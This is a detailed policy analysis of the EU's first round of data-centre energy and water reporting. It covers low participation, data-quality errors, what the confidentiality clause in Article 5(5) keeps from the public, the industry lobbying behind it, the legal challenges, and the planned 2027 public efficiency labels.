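
These results come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). The consultancy EY wrote the report with two research institutes, AIT and Borderstep, and it does not represent the Commission's official position. It covers all the data the Commission had received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. The figures are for 2023, before much of the current boom in building AI data centres.

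The researchers signed a confidentiality declaration and received only some of the fields in each entry, without names or municipalities. They did not receive server capacity either, the one field meant to measure computing, so the assessment has no figure for how many operators filled it in.

### How the researchers estimated participation

No member state could tell the researchers how many data centres operate on its territory. They started from Data Centre Map, an online directory in which operators list their own sites, and adjusted its numbers with information from national associations and companies. This gave a total of 2,199 data centres in the EU, so the 770 that reported make up 35%. *What we learned from data centre disclosures in Europe from the E.E.D*, by the non-profit Green Web Foundation, puts participation at around 36%.

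The true reporting rate could be higher or lower. Listing in the directory is voluntary, so there may be more data centres than the researchers counted. But their estimate of 2,199 also includes an unknown number of sites below 500 kW, most of which have no duty to report. The researchers counted 608 reporting sites above 500 kW but found no figure for the total number of such sites. If a third of the 2,199 were below the threshold, 608 of about 1,466 sites required to report would have done so, or 41%.

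Germany's estimated reporting rate depends on which directory is used to count its data centres. The assessment's final estimate is 456 data centres, so the 335 that reported are 73% of the total. A sample table in the same assessment uses a different directory, Cloudscene, and gives 529, which would lower the rate to 63%.

Directories are also likely to miss some large AI training sites. Colocation operators list their buildings to attract customers, but an AI developer that builds a data centre for its own use has no such reason to list it. Its site could therefore be missing from both the EU database and the estimate of how many sites the database lacks.

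### Coverage by country

Germany accounts for 44% of all entries. The table lists the eleven countries with the most data centres, each of which reported at least four, and groups the rest. The last column counts only sites that disclosed their installed power.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share | Reporting sites above 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
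| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% | 0 |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% | 0 |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% | 2 |
| Denmark | 58 | 17 | 29% | 2 |
| Other 16 states | 414 | 45 | 11% | 2 |

Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia have no entries. Estonia sent figures for three data centres, but as ranges, which the researchers could not use. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site, and Luxembourg had two.

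Germany and the Netherlands, the two countries that had their own reporting schemes in 2024, both delivered their data late. Germany still has the highest participation rate in the EU. Its national threshold is 300 kW, lower than the EU's, and 57 of its entries are for sites between 100 and 500 kW. The Dutch record is weaker because only 54 of the 85 data centres that reported appear in the breakdown by installed power, so an official could not tell whether the other 31 entries describe server rooms or large campuses.

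Ireland, which hosts much of Europe's cloud computing, had trouble setting up a system to collect the data. The database has only 18 entries for Ireland, though the researchers expected 123 data centres there. All 18 exceed 500 kW, and four exceed 10 MW.

Reporting rates are also low in several places where developers may want to train AI models. Training tends to go to regions with plenty of available power, such as the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe, according to *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report*, a Data Centre & Network News summary of the industry association's annual market survey. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden together, 49 of an estimated 233 data centres reported, or 21%. In Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, 75 of 450 did, or 17%, compared with 65% in Germany and France combined.

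Only 55 entries across the EU are for sites with a disclosed power above 10 MW. Large AI training sites would mostly be in this group, since 10 MW of the illustrative accelerators used earlier could perform 10^25 operations in about 40 days. The researchers could not break their estimate of 2,199 down by size, so the number of sites this large that failed to report is unknown. Large operators have more staff to handle reporting and more to lose from ignoring the law, so their participation may be higher than 35%, but this is a guess, and an official looking for a particular cluster would need more reliable evidence.

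### Filled-in fields and believable figures

The operators who reported filled in most of the fields that the researchers examined:

| Field | Share of entries with a valid value |
|---|---|
| Year of entry into operation | 100% |
| Computer room floor area | 98.8% |
| Total energy consumption | 96.9% |
| IT energy consumption | 96.3% |
| Installed IT power demand | 93.9% |
| Type of data centre | 92.7% |
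| Total renewable energy | 92.6% |
| Waste heat reused | 91.1% |
| Total water input | 90.6% |
| Cooling degree days | 82.4% |
| Energy from back-up generators | 78.1% |
| Average waste heat temperature | 73.2% |

The researchers counted a value in this table as valid if the field was not empty and, where zero made no sense, not zero. A figure of a hundred times a site's real energy use would therefore count as valid.

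To find such mistakes, the researchers first compared fields that limit each other. A data centre's computers cannot use more energy than the whole site, yet about 1% of the entries compared, or roughly seven, had IT energy above total energy. About 4% of entries had more renewable energy than total energy. Simon Hinterholzer of Borderstep mentions the impossible IT energy figures in Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* and says data quality was sometimes low enough to require corrections.

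Another check compared each site's installed power in kilowatts with its annual energy use in kilowatt-hours. A site passed this very lenient test if it used at least as much energy in the year as its computers would use in one hour at full power. About 21 of the 756 data centres (2.8%) failed. Almost the only explanations are a wrong unit, a misplaced decimal point or a site that had barely opened.

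The researchers then looked for values outside a realistic range. For full-load hours, they calculated how long a site would have to run at its installed power to use the energy it reported. A year has 8,760 hours, so a much higher result suggests that the power figure is too low or the energy figure too high. A result below 50 hours suggests the opposite, or that the site opened late in the year. Only 68.7% of entries passed this test. Installed power and energy use are the two most useful figures for judging the size of a computing site, so an official would have reason to doubt size estimates based on nearly a third of the entries.

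The European Commission's assessment gives an overall reliability rate of 76.8%, which is hard to interpret because it is higher than the 68.7% for full-load hours alone. That would be impossible if a site had to pass every test to count as reliable. The assessment also lists 183 potentially unreliable entries for full-load hours but only 151 overall. The researchers may have accepted some entries that failed a test after looking at them more closely. Until the criterion for overall reliability is known, the 68.7% is a better guide to how reliable the power and energy figures are.

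The share of entries without a power figure is uncertain. The assessment gives it as a little over 2% in the text and 6.1% in the table on completeness, and its breakdown by size leaves out 72 of the 770 sites, or 9%.

Some odd figures are correct. When a new data centre opens, the operator may start the cooling and charge the batteries before many servers arrive, which gives the site a very high PUE in its first report. The researchers accept such values if other fields explain them, such as a recent opening date. Because so many AI sites are new, a program that deleted all extreme values would probably remove a large cluster from the data in the cluster's first year.

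### Reported totals against other estimates

The data centres that reported had a combined installed IT power of 3.7 GW and used 14.1 TWh in 2023. The energy figure seems roughly consistent with the assessment's average of 19.8 GWh per site, which gives about 14.8 TWh when multiplied by the number of sites with a valid figure.

The same calculation fails for power. The average installed power of 17,075 kW implies a total of about 12.3 GW, more than three times the researchers' total of 3.7 GW. The median site has only 1,287 kW, so a few enormous values must have inflated the average. The researchers presumably removed them before calculating the total. If the operator of just one 4 MW data centre entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, the database would show a 4 GW site, larger than all the others put together.

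Some suspicious values may remain in the total. French sites account for 35% of the installed power but only 17% of the energy. If they used as much energy per kilowatt as German sites, their reported energy would correspond to about 500 MW of equipment, not the 1,311 MW in the table. A handful of wrong entries seems at least as likely an explanation as a lot of idle or newly installed equipment. An official who used the national totals to decide where to look for large clusters would start with France, possibly because of data errors.

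In Greece, by contrast, the reported energy use is too high for the reported power. Sites reported 1.78 MW of installed power and 36.9 GWh of energy use. Computers with a total power of 1.78 MW can use at most 15.6 GWh in a year, or about 25 GWh for the whole site at the Greek average PUE of 1.63. The likely reason is that two of the six Greek operators gave an energy figure but no power figure, so the two totals cover different sites.

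The Commission also runs an online dashboard of aggregated data, according to its data-centre page. Aggregates released in April 2026 covered 776 data centres with 6.4 GW of installed IT power and a weighted PUE of 1.36. The July 2025 assessment had the same PUE and only six fewer sites, but 2.7 GW less power. The six extra sites would have to average about 440 MW each to account for the increase. More likely, operators or officials corrected figures, filled in missing ones or treated extreme values differently. The total is not yet a dependable measure of capacity, since it rose by more than 70% with hardly any new sites.

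InfoCom puts total EU data-centre capacity at 12 GW in 2025 and consumption at 68 TWh in 2024. The April aggregates include 53% of that capacity, and the July 2025 assessment includes 31%. The reported energy is only 21% of that consumption.

These percentages are not real coverage rates, partly because the figures come from different years. The 12 GW may also include power that a building could supply to equipment not yet installed, as market estimates often do, while the database mostly counts installed equipment. The 12 GW could also include small and military data centres, which do not have to report.

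EUDCA's latest survey, as Data Centre & Network News summarises it, puts IT power in Europe at 10.5 GW for 2023 and 14.8 GW for 2025, with London among the main markets. The 2023 figure is the appropriate one to compare with the database's first round, in which the reported 3.7 GW was 35% of that total. The database's share of EU capacity would be somewhat larger, because part of the 10.5 GW is outside the EU.

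All these comparisons support the conclusion that a large part of the EU's computing capacity was missing from the first round of reporting, but they do not establish whether the missing share was closer to half or two-thirds.

### Why sites and figures are missing

In the first round, operators could leave out their energy, water, waste-heat and renewable-energy figures if they gave reasons. In the first two rounds, colocation operators could estimate server and storage capacity. These exceptions explain little of the gap, because operators still had to file a report, and nearly all those who filed gave their energy use anyway.

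Colocation is a more serious obstacle. Customers' contracts may forbid the operator from sharing information about their machines, and in a building with many customers, nobody may have the figures for the whole site. This explains empty fields in reports better than it explains missing reports, though the researchers offer it as one reason why some data centres did not report at all. Hinterholzer points out in Techzine that the problem mainly affects data on the computing equipment, while operators can usually get the figures for electricity and water.

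Uptime Institute (2025) wrote that operators' duty to collect equipment and traffic data from tenants "has proved to be unworkable". It also objected to how the database handles server capacity, because customers in the same building may measure ordinary servers and GPU servers in different ways, and adding up the results makes no sense. It wants separate entries for the two kinds of server, with the operator stating which measure it used.

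That proposal would help an official looking for accelerators, because a separate entry for GPU servers would at least show that a site has them. In consultations for the assessment, some other operators instead suggested dropping figures that depend on customers, such as IT specifications and storage indicators. This would make reports easier to complete and more accurate on average, but it would remove the little information they contain about the machines.

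Colocation customers are often the companies an AI regulator would be most interested in. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports in *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rent more data-centre capacity from colocation companies than any other customers. Even if every colocation operator reported on time, much of these four companies' equipment could still appear only as a single electricity-use figure under the operator's name.

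Other gaps arise because older and smaller data centres often lack the necessary meters, Hinterholzer says. Some definitions also make the figures misleading, even where the meters are good. For example, operators report the water that enters a site rather than the amount it consumes, so a site that returns most of its water can report the same figure as one that evaporates it all.

The reporting system was hard to use, which discouraged people from reporting. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 participants who rated their experience of the scheme called it difficult or fairly difficult. Operators had trouble uploading data for several sites at once, and some could not see parts of the website in their browser. The European Commission's researchers also surveyed users, but only nine answered most of the questions. Five of the nine found the instructions for the indicators unclear,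 which could explain some of the figures reported in the wrong units.

Operators risked little by reporting late or not at all. The Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for operators who failed to report. Some national schemes have penalties, but countries still without a national law probably do not. No comprehensive list of operators exists, so officials can't remind or fine those they don't know about.

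No one systematically checked the figures when they arrived. At the time of the assessment, the Commission's software had no automated validation, so it would have accepted an entry in which the IT equipment used more energy than the whole data centre. Some national schemes automatically rejected impossible values and had experts review unusual ones. The Commission planned to add similar checks, with warnings that appear as the operator types.

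Such warnings would be easy to add and would remove many of the worst mistakes, but they would do little against an operator who wanted to hide something. The operator of a 20 MW hall could report 12 MW and reduce the energy and water figures in proportion, and every ratio would still look normal. An official would need an electricity bill, a grid company's meter readings or a site visit to discover this.

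People outside government cannot check individual entries for mistakes either. After facing objections based on commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou submitted a new request to the Commission for anonymised figures on each facility.

Participation and data quality should improve as operators get used to the system. The waivers for energy and water have ended, and Hinterholzer expected later rounds to bring more and better data. But the industry was still unconvinced at the end of 2025. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE opposes minimum performance standards, arguing that there is still no robust baseline from several reporting rounds. The association represents technology companies that would have to meet those standards, so it has an interest in emphasising the weaknesses of the data, but its objection is reasonable given the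 evidence from the first round.

### What independent inventories can add

Journalists and researchers have been compiling their own lists. The largest for Europe comes from the media organisation Investigate Europe, which worked with the NGO Data for Good, the consultancy Hubblo and media outlets in 12 countries. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes this inventory of around 2,900 data centres in 32 countries, about 800 of them still being planned. The team spent a year gathering information from commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images.

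This approach has two advantages over the official database. It doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, because large cooling units on a roof are visible from above whether or not anyone has filed a report. It can also include a site years before it opens. But the inventory's energy, water and emissions figures are estimates, and an operator with a meter could provide much more accurate ones if it reported correctly.

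Excluding planned projects, the inventory lists about 2,100 active data centres, close to the 2,199 that the Commission's researchers expected. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the inventory covers at least five countries outside the EU and may use a different minimum size. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that the researchers greatly overestimated the number of data centres, which would have made participation look lower than it was.

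The inventory can also be used to check the official data against a few known sites. Schmidt and Joyner estimate that emissions are highest at three Google data centres, Eemshaven and Middenmeer in the Netherlands and Saint-Ghislain in Belgium. Both Dutch sites should be well above 10 MW, yet the first round contained only one Dutch entry with a disclosed power above 10 MW. At least one of the two therefore seems to be missing, or to be among the 31 Dutch entries without a usable power figure. Google could also have reported a campus as several smaller data centres. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but an official with access to the names could quickly find out.

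Neither this inventory nor the best-known global one gives the number of large AI sites in the EU. Schmidt and Joyner count 76 "hyperscale" projects, which account for almost a third of estimated current emissions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta operate half of these projects. But "hyperscale" refers to size, and such a site may mostly store files and run business software. The 76 projects are also spread over all 32 countries, not only the EU.

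The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large "AI factories" being built or expanded around the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Their combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW when they are complete, an average of about 540 MW each. One site of that size would have more installed power than all the reporting data centres in Ireland and Denmark combined in 2023, about 510 MW.

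Sites this large are hard to hide from satellites and few enough for a small team to track. Smaller clusters are harder to track. A 20 MW hall of accelerators inside an existing colocation building may look the same from above as it did when it held ordinary servers, so the operator's report could be the only regular record that the site exists.

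## What is published and what stays confidential

The Commission can see every entry in the database, and each member state can see the entries for its own territory. The public gets only national and EU totals and averages. Under Article 5(5) of the 2024 Regulation, officials must keep the figures for individual data centres confidential even if someone formally requests them. Journalists, researchers and members of the European Parliament have challenged this rule, so far without success.

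### Who sees what

Article 5 of the European Commission's 2024 Regulation gives the Commission access to all reported information, and each member state access to the information reported by data centres on its territory. It does not provide for one member state to see another's entries. If a developer trained a model across linked sites in Belgium and the Netherlands, only the Commission could compare the two entries.

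Annex IV lists what the Commission publishes for each country and for the EU as a whole:

- the number of reporting data centres, and how many fall into each size band
- their total installed IT power, energy consumption and water input
- the averages of the four ratios (PUE, WUE, energy reuse and renewable energy) for all data centres together, for each type and for each size band

The five size bands depend on installed IT power: very small (100 to 500 kW), small (500 kW to 1 MW), medium (1 to 2 MW), large (2 to 10 MW) and very large (above 10 MW). The lowest band is below the EU threshold, but some sites in it report under stricter national rules such as Germany's. The highest band has no upper limit, so a 12 MW colocation building and a 500 MW AI campus each count as one very large data centre. Annex IV does not include the combined power of the sites in each band.

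It also leaves out server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic, even as national totals. Outsiders can track the installed power of a country's data centres, but not their reported computing capacity.

The published averages weight each site by its total energy use, so the largest sites dominate. If nine data centres each use 10 GWh with a PUE of 1.6, and one uses 410 GWh with a PUE of 1.2, the average is about 1.27, although nine of the ten sites do much worse than that.

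### What the totals can reveal

The Commission may publish a country's average for a type or size band of data centre only if it includes at least three sites. This minimum does not apply to the national totals or to the average for all sites in the country. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site in the first round. If applied literally, Annex IV would make that site's power, energy and water figures public as the national totals. In Luxembourg, which had two reporting sites, either operator could subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's.

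The size bands can also narrow down a large site's capacity. Suppose a country has one small, one medium and one very large reporting data centre, with a total of 43 MW. The small one has between 0.5 and 1 MW and the medium one between 1 and 2 MW, so the very large one must have between 40 and 41.5 MW.

In a country with more data centres, an outsider can compare two years. The figures below are hypothetical:

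| Published figure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting data centres | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Data centres above 10 MW | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Installed IT power | 90 MW | 190 MW | +100 MW |
| Total energy consumption | 500 GWh | 1,100 GWh | +600 GWh |
| Average PUE | 1.40 | 1.29 | −0.11 |

If the original twelve sites reported the same figures in both years, the new one has 100 MW of installed IT power and used 600 GWh. Because the average PUE is weighted by energy, the outsider can also work out the new site's PUE:

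(1.29 × 1,100 − 1.40 × 500) ÷ 600 ≈ 1.2

Its computers therefore used about 500 GWh, enough for roughly fifty training runs of 10^25 operations on the illustrative accelerators used earlier. The outsider would still not know whether the site contains accelerators, but a competitor would have learned most of what Article 5(5) is meant to keep confidential. The method works best for very large sites in small countries, which may have the most to lose from exposure.

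The subtraction is reliable only if the other twelve sites' entries stayed the same. If three of them, with 30 MW in total, fail to report in the second year and four older sites, with 130 MW in total, report for the first time, the count still rises to 13 and the installed power to 190 MW, although nobody has built anything. The same totals would result if an existing operator added 99 MW and a new 1 MW site opened. Operators can also change the totals by correcting an error, switching from installed to rated power or splitting a campus into several entries. The Commission doesn't publish the names of the reporting sites, so an outsider can't check which of these happened. Officials with access to the entries can check, but they don't need the subtraction because they can see each site's power directly.

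Such changes are common. In the Netherlands, the number of data centres with published reports rose by 24 to 104 in a year, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Of these, 27% gave no figures for total and IT energy, and the data centres that left them out accounted for 48% of the reported floor space. If they fill in the missing figures next year, Dutch energy use will appear to jump. About a hundred Irish data centres were missing from the first round, and they could also appear in later rounds without any new construction.

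The same doubt affects the EU totals. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the 2025 consumption of the data centres that reported at 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. Electricity use was 26% higher than in 2024 and water use 52% higher, but because the data are incomplete, they don't show how much of the increase is real. Subtraction is therefore more useful for checking a site already known, for instance from a building permit, than for discovering one.

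### The duty to publish and the duty of confidentiality

Article 12 of the EED obliges member states to require owners and operators to publish the listed information on their data centres, except where EU or national law protects it as a trade or business secret or as confidential. The Commission must make the database public "on an aggregated level". Under these rules, the public can get a site's figures from its operator and the totals from the Commission.

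The third rule, in Article 5(5) of the 2024 Regulation, requires the Commission and the member states to keep confidential all information and indicators that operators of individual data centres report to the database. They must treat it as commercially sensitive under both Regulation 1049/2001, which covers public access to documents held by EU institutions, and Directive 2003/4, which covers public access to environmental information held by national authorities.

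The confidentiality duty does not bind operators, who remain free to publish their own figures. The recitals still state that operators should "make public" a separate set of figures for each data centre. The duty also doesn't cover what officials learn in other ways, such as from an environmental permit. But if an operator doesn't publish its figures, the public can't get them from the officials who hold them.

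AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* argues that the clause contradicts the directive, which requires publication unless an exception applies. A delegated act can't override the law it is based on. This objection is weak against the published aggregates, since Article 12 provides for them, but much stronger against Article 5(5). Under the directive, someone has to decide whether a figure is a trade secret before withholding it. Article 5(5) skips that step and covers every field, including the site's name and its cooling degree days. Operators must take the cooling degree days from open-access weather data, so the Regulation classifies a number anyone can look up as commercially sensitive.

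### How the clause entered the text

The first public draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2023), dates from 11 December 2023. It provided for publishing data in aggregated form and gave the Commission and member states the same access as the final version, but had no confidentiality clause. A public consultation on the draft ran until 15 January 2024.

On the last day, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) submitted a response proposing a paragraph for Article 5 and a recital to justify it. Microsoft proposed the same article. The Regulation that the Commission adopted in March 2024 included DIGITALEUROPE's paragraph almost word for word, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), published by Investigate Europe in April 2026. In an interview in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026), Schmidt says the Commission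 also corrected a typo. He may mean the directive's number, which DIGITALEUROPE's recital gives as 2023/1719 instead of 2023/1791.

The Commission did not accept two other requests from DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted the four ratios for each site to be confidential and wanted officials to erase all entries within two years. Erasure would have made the database much less useful as a register, because officials could not have followed a site's growth over several years. Leaving the ratios out of Article 5(5) made it easier for the Commission to introduce public labels later.

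The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official speaking anonymously added that the Commission had, as usual, analysed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it. On the day the investigation appeared, Commission spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying", according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

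The December draft only partly supports the Commission. It already limited the Commission to publishing aggregates, but it did not stop anyone from requesting an individual entry, and the new clause was aimed at such requests. The documents leave little doubt about where the wording came from but are less clear about who persuaded the Commission. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by environmental lawyers, notes that the consultation was much broader than these two submissions and that member states' comments also led to changes. The lawyers found no detailed official explanation for Article 5(5).

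### The reasons for secrecy

Industry gave two main reasons for the clause, competition and security. Microsoft argued, in a submission quoted by Landmark Chambers, that electricity and traffic figures would show competitors where demand was strongest and therefore where to invest. DIGITALEUROPE feared that competitors could work out a cloud company's hardware and services from the number of racks at a site, especially if they combined it with other indicators. Under the final Regulation, operators do not have to report the number of racks, but competitors could still learn something from installed power and floor area.

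Microsoft warned that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could calculate how much traffic would overwhelm it. Attackers might also identify strategically important sites by their high energy use, and some data centres hold government data at secret locations. This concern is reasonable for large AI training sites, where a stolen model could be very valuable. But much of the security argument depends on the bandwidth and traffic fields, which the 2026 Regulation would remove.

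These reasons justify withholding some figures more than others. A site's yearly water use seems unlikely to help an attacker. Elsewhere in its response, DIGITALEUROPE itself suggested a narrower solution, with guidance on which data should stay non-public for individual sites. It cited a draft technical report for the Commission from June 2023, which had already classed data on storage, processing and traffic as non-public. The Commission could have protected those fields and left energy and water to the ordinary rules on access.

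According to sources close to the matter, the Commission also worries that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Schmidt and Joyner point out that most eligible data centres had not reported anyway. Participation could still fall further, but reporting is compulsory, and a government that fears non-compliance can impose penalties.

### Requests for individual figures

In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all individual entries. By then the Commission had itself received several requests and refused them all, as Schmidt explains in the interview with Jahangir.

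One of these requests came from Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, whom the Commission had earlier refused under Article 5(5). In February 2026 he asked for an anonymised version of the 2023 and 2024 figures for each reporting site in Greece, and elsewhere in the EU if available, with a number in place of each operator's name. The Commission extended its deadline to 9 April and then replied. He later wrote that he would consider whether to take further action.

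Anonymity would protect ordinary data centres better than the largest ones. For example, only six Greek operators reported in the first round. If one entry showed 100 MW and the others a few megawatts each, anyone who followed the Greek market could probably identify the large site.

The Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports made the broadest attempt to obtain the data. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and one to the Commission for a sample of its dataset. The Netherlands has some public figures for individual sites, but other member states refused. Hale's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (2026) reports that 44 of 186 Dutch data centres had public electricity data and 47 had public water data, about a quarter in each case.

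Green Web Foundation's *An EED update* explains that Dutch operators could keep information from the public by claiming a trade secret, but still had to give it to the government. Article 12 describes a similar system, with publication as the rule and exceptions for secrets. The Dutch case also shows how little the public may learn if many operators use the exception or don't report at all. Uptime Institute's figures from a year earlier imply that about 76 Dutch sites had published their energy use, so the two counts probably use different years or criteria.

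Germany, the other country with its own database, could move towards more secrecy. AlgorithmWatch cites research by two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Campact, which found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the industry association Bitkom were lobbying there to make information on individual data centres a business secret. They argued that German law should match the EU rules.

### The political challenge and the Aarhus complaint

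In May 2026, 35 MEPs wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to delete "Microsoft's amendment". Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the MEPs called the clause unlawful and argued that the Commission's email to national authorities ignored the need to weigh commercial confidentiality against the public interest. A week later, Weise (2026) reported in *Don’t let Big Tech hide ecological cost of AI* that the head of the European Environment Agency had also called on the EU to make technology companies disclose their data centres' ecological footprint.

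The MEPs wanted the change before the Commission finished revising the rules. In September the Commission adopted the 2026 Regulation, which will make efficiency ratings public but keep each site's energy and water consumption confidential.

A week later, Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty the EU joined in 2005, gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is violating all three rights, because people can't take part properly in a decision about a data centre without knowing how much strain such sites put on the grid or how much water they use. In the complaint, Lighthouse Reports also objects to the new labels,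 arguing that no technical obstacle prevents the Commission from publishing actual consumption.

The Committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint, according to the Greek news report *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers* (Dnews). The Commission did not respond to a request for comment. On 6 November, *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) still described the challenge only as filed, and there was no public sign of a ruling by early December. By then, journalists were publishing their own estimates for individual sites. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, called it "a scandal" that they had to do this while the authorities held the data (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026, *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars*).

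A Committee ruling against the EU would not open the database at once, because the Committee is not a court and can't annul a regulation. According to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*, the Committee has found the EU in breach five times on access to justice and public participation, and two of those cases remain open. A person whose request has met a final refusal from the Commission could instead go to the EU's General Court and argue that Article 5(5) conflicts with higher-ranking law.

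### How strong the legal case is

The Convention allows authorities to withhold commercial information if the law protects its confidentiality for a legitimate economic reason. But they must interpret this exception narrowly and take the public interest in disclosure into account. It is unclear whether a regulation can make that judgement in advance for every data centre.

Landmark Chambers discusses two decisions that suggest a blanket confidentiality rule isn't allowed. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities applying Directive 2003/4 must weigh the interests in each individual case. A general rule may set criteria for that assessment but can't replace it. In a complaint against Slovakia, the Aarhus Committee considered a nuclear authority's list of information that officials always had to keep secret. It found that Slovakia had breached the Aarhus Convention by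 declaring whole categories of environmental information confidential without any possibility of release.

Article 5(5) looks a lot like the Slovak list. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the article could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention and said he could not recall a comparable case.

The Commission's best defence may be to read its own clause, Article 5(5), narrowly. Regulation 1049/2001 protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 5(5) could mean only that disclosure would affect commercial interests, leaving officials to decide whether the public interest is greater. This reading would bring the clause closer to the case law, but it fits poorly with the order to keep "all information" confidential, and the Commission did not mention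 such an assessment in its email to national authorities.

The public has a stronger right to information on emissions. Under Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention to the EU's own institutions, commercial interests cannot justify withholding it. Papaevangelou based his request on this rule and on case C-673/13 P, in which the Court of Justice interpreted "information on emissions into the environment" broadly. But the court also held that information does not qualify merely because it has some link to emissions, even a direct one.

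The case for disclosure under the emissions rule is probably strongest for the energy a site gets from its back-up generators, because they burn fuel and emit gases on site. The case is less certain for total electricity use, since the emissions usually come from power stations elsewhere and depend on how those stations generate the electricity. Operators also report water input, the types of refrigerant they use and the heat they reuse, but not how much water they discharge, how much refrigerant leaks or how much heat they release. The emissions rule alone might therefore make only a few fields public.

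Weighing the interests case by case could lead to more disclosure, because environmental information is a much wider category than emissions and almost certainly includes energy and water use. Server capacity is less closely connected to the environment and easier to defend as a trade secret. So even if the complaint succeeds, the public is more likely to learn how much electricity and water a large site uses than what computers it contains.

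## The public label for each facility from 2027

From August 2027, the database is due to turn part of each operator's confidential report into a public electronic label. The label grades energy efficiency and water efficiency separately and gives some details of the site's energy supply. It will probably also name the site and its operator, but it doesn't give total electricity use or describe the computers.

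### From the yearly report to the label

Operators will still report on the previous calendar year by 15 May. National officials then have three months to check the figures and confirm that reporting is complete. According to Mondaq (2026), the database automatically generates the labels by 15 August and supplies them to operators, who must make them available to anyone who asks. Operators can post the labels on a free website or refer people to the database. Each label will be available in all official EU languages and have a QR code linking to its public entry, according to Infocom.

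A label is valid until 15 August of the following year. If a country's officials haven't confirmed its data by then, the old label can stay in use until the new one appears, but not beyond 31 December. In 2027 there will be no old labels, so a country that confirms its data late could leave all its data centres without one. This could easily happen, given the delays in the first reporting round.

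The first labels will describe 2026, so their newest information will be nineteen and a half months old when they expire in August 2028, or two years old if they stay in use until the end of that year. A data centre that opens in January 2027 should get its first label in August 2028, unless its operator volunteers for an earlier one.

### Where the act stands

The Commission adopted the 2026 Regulation on 21 September 2026, but it can enter into force only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within two months. Either can extend this period by another two months. The Regulation then has to appear in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, and enters into force twenty days later. Some legal summaries still call it a proposal because of these remaining steps.

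Counted from the day of adoption, the two months ended around 21 November. Parliament and the Council were still examining the act when the industry committee discussed it on 10 November, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. Apparently no objection, extension or publication in the Official Journal has been reported since then, so the label rules can't yet be treated as law. Even with an extension, they could take effect in time for the May 2027 reports.

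An objection seems unlikely because it would require a majority of all MEPs or a qualified majority in the Council, and the Commission has already conceded the most divisive issue. Ten member states, including France and Italy, had demanded that it recognise nuclear power as clean, according to Techzine's *EU data center sustainability label delayed over nuclear controversy*. The Commission reportedly replied that it had no political mandate to promote low-carbon sources other than renewables. But it published a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), and the adopted act includes nuclear energy.

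MEPs who want more openness also have little reason to block the act. At the November meeting, the Spanish Social Democrat Nicolás González Casares asked for consumption figures for each site. But Parliament can't add those figures to a delegated act. If it objected, the public would lose the labels, and the confidentiality clause in the 2024 Regulation would still apply.

### What the label shows

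Legal summaries are the source here for the adopted act's grades and its items on energy, heat and grid services. One of them, Mondaq's *Regulation establishing common rating scheme for data centres* (2026), adds that the label gives percentages for contributions to new capacity.

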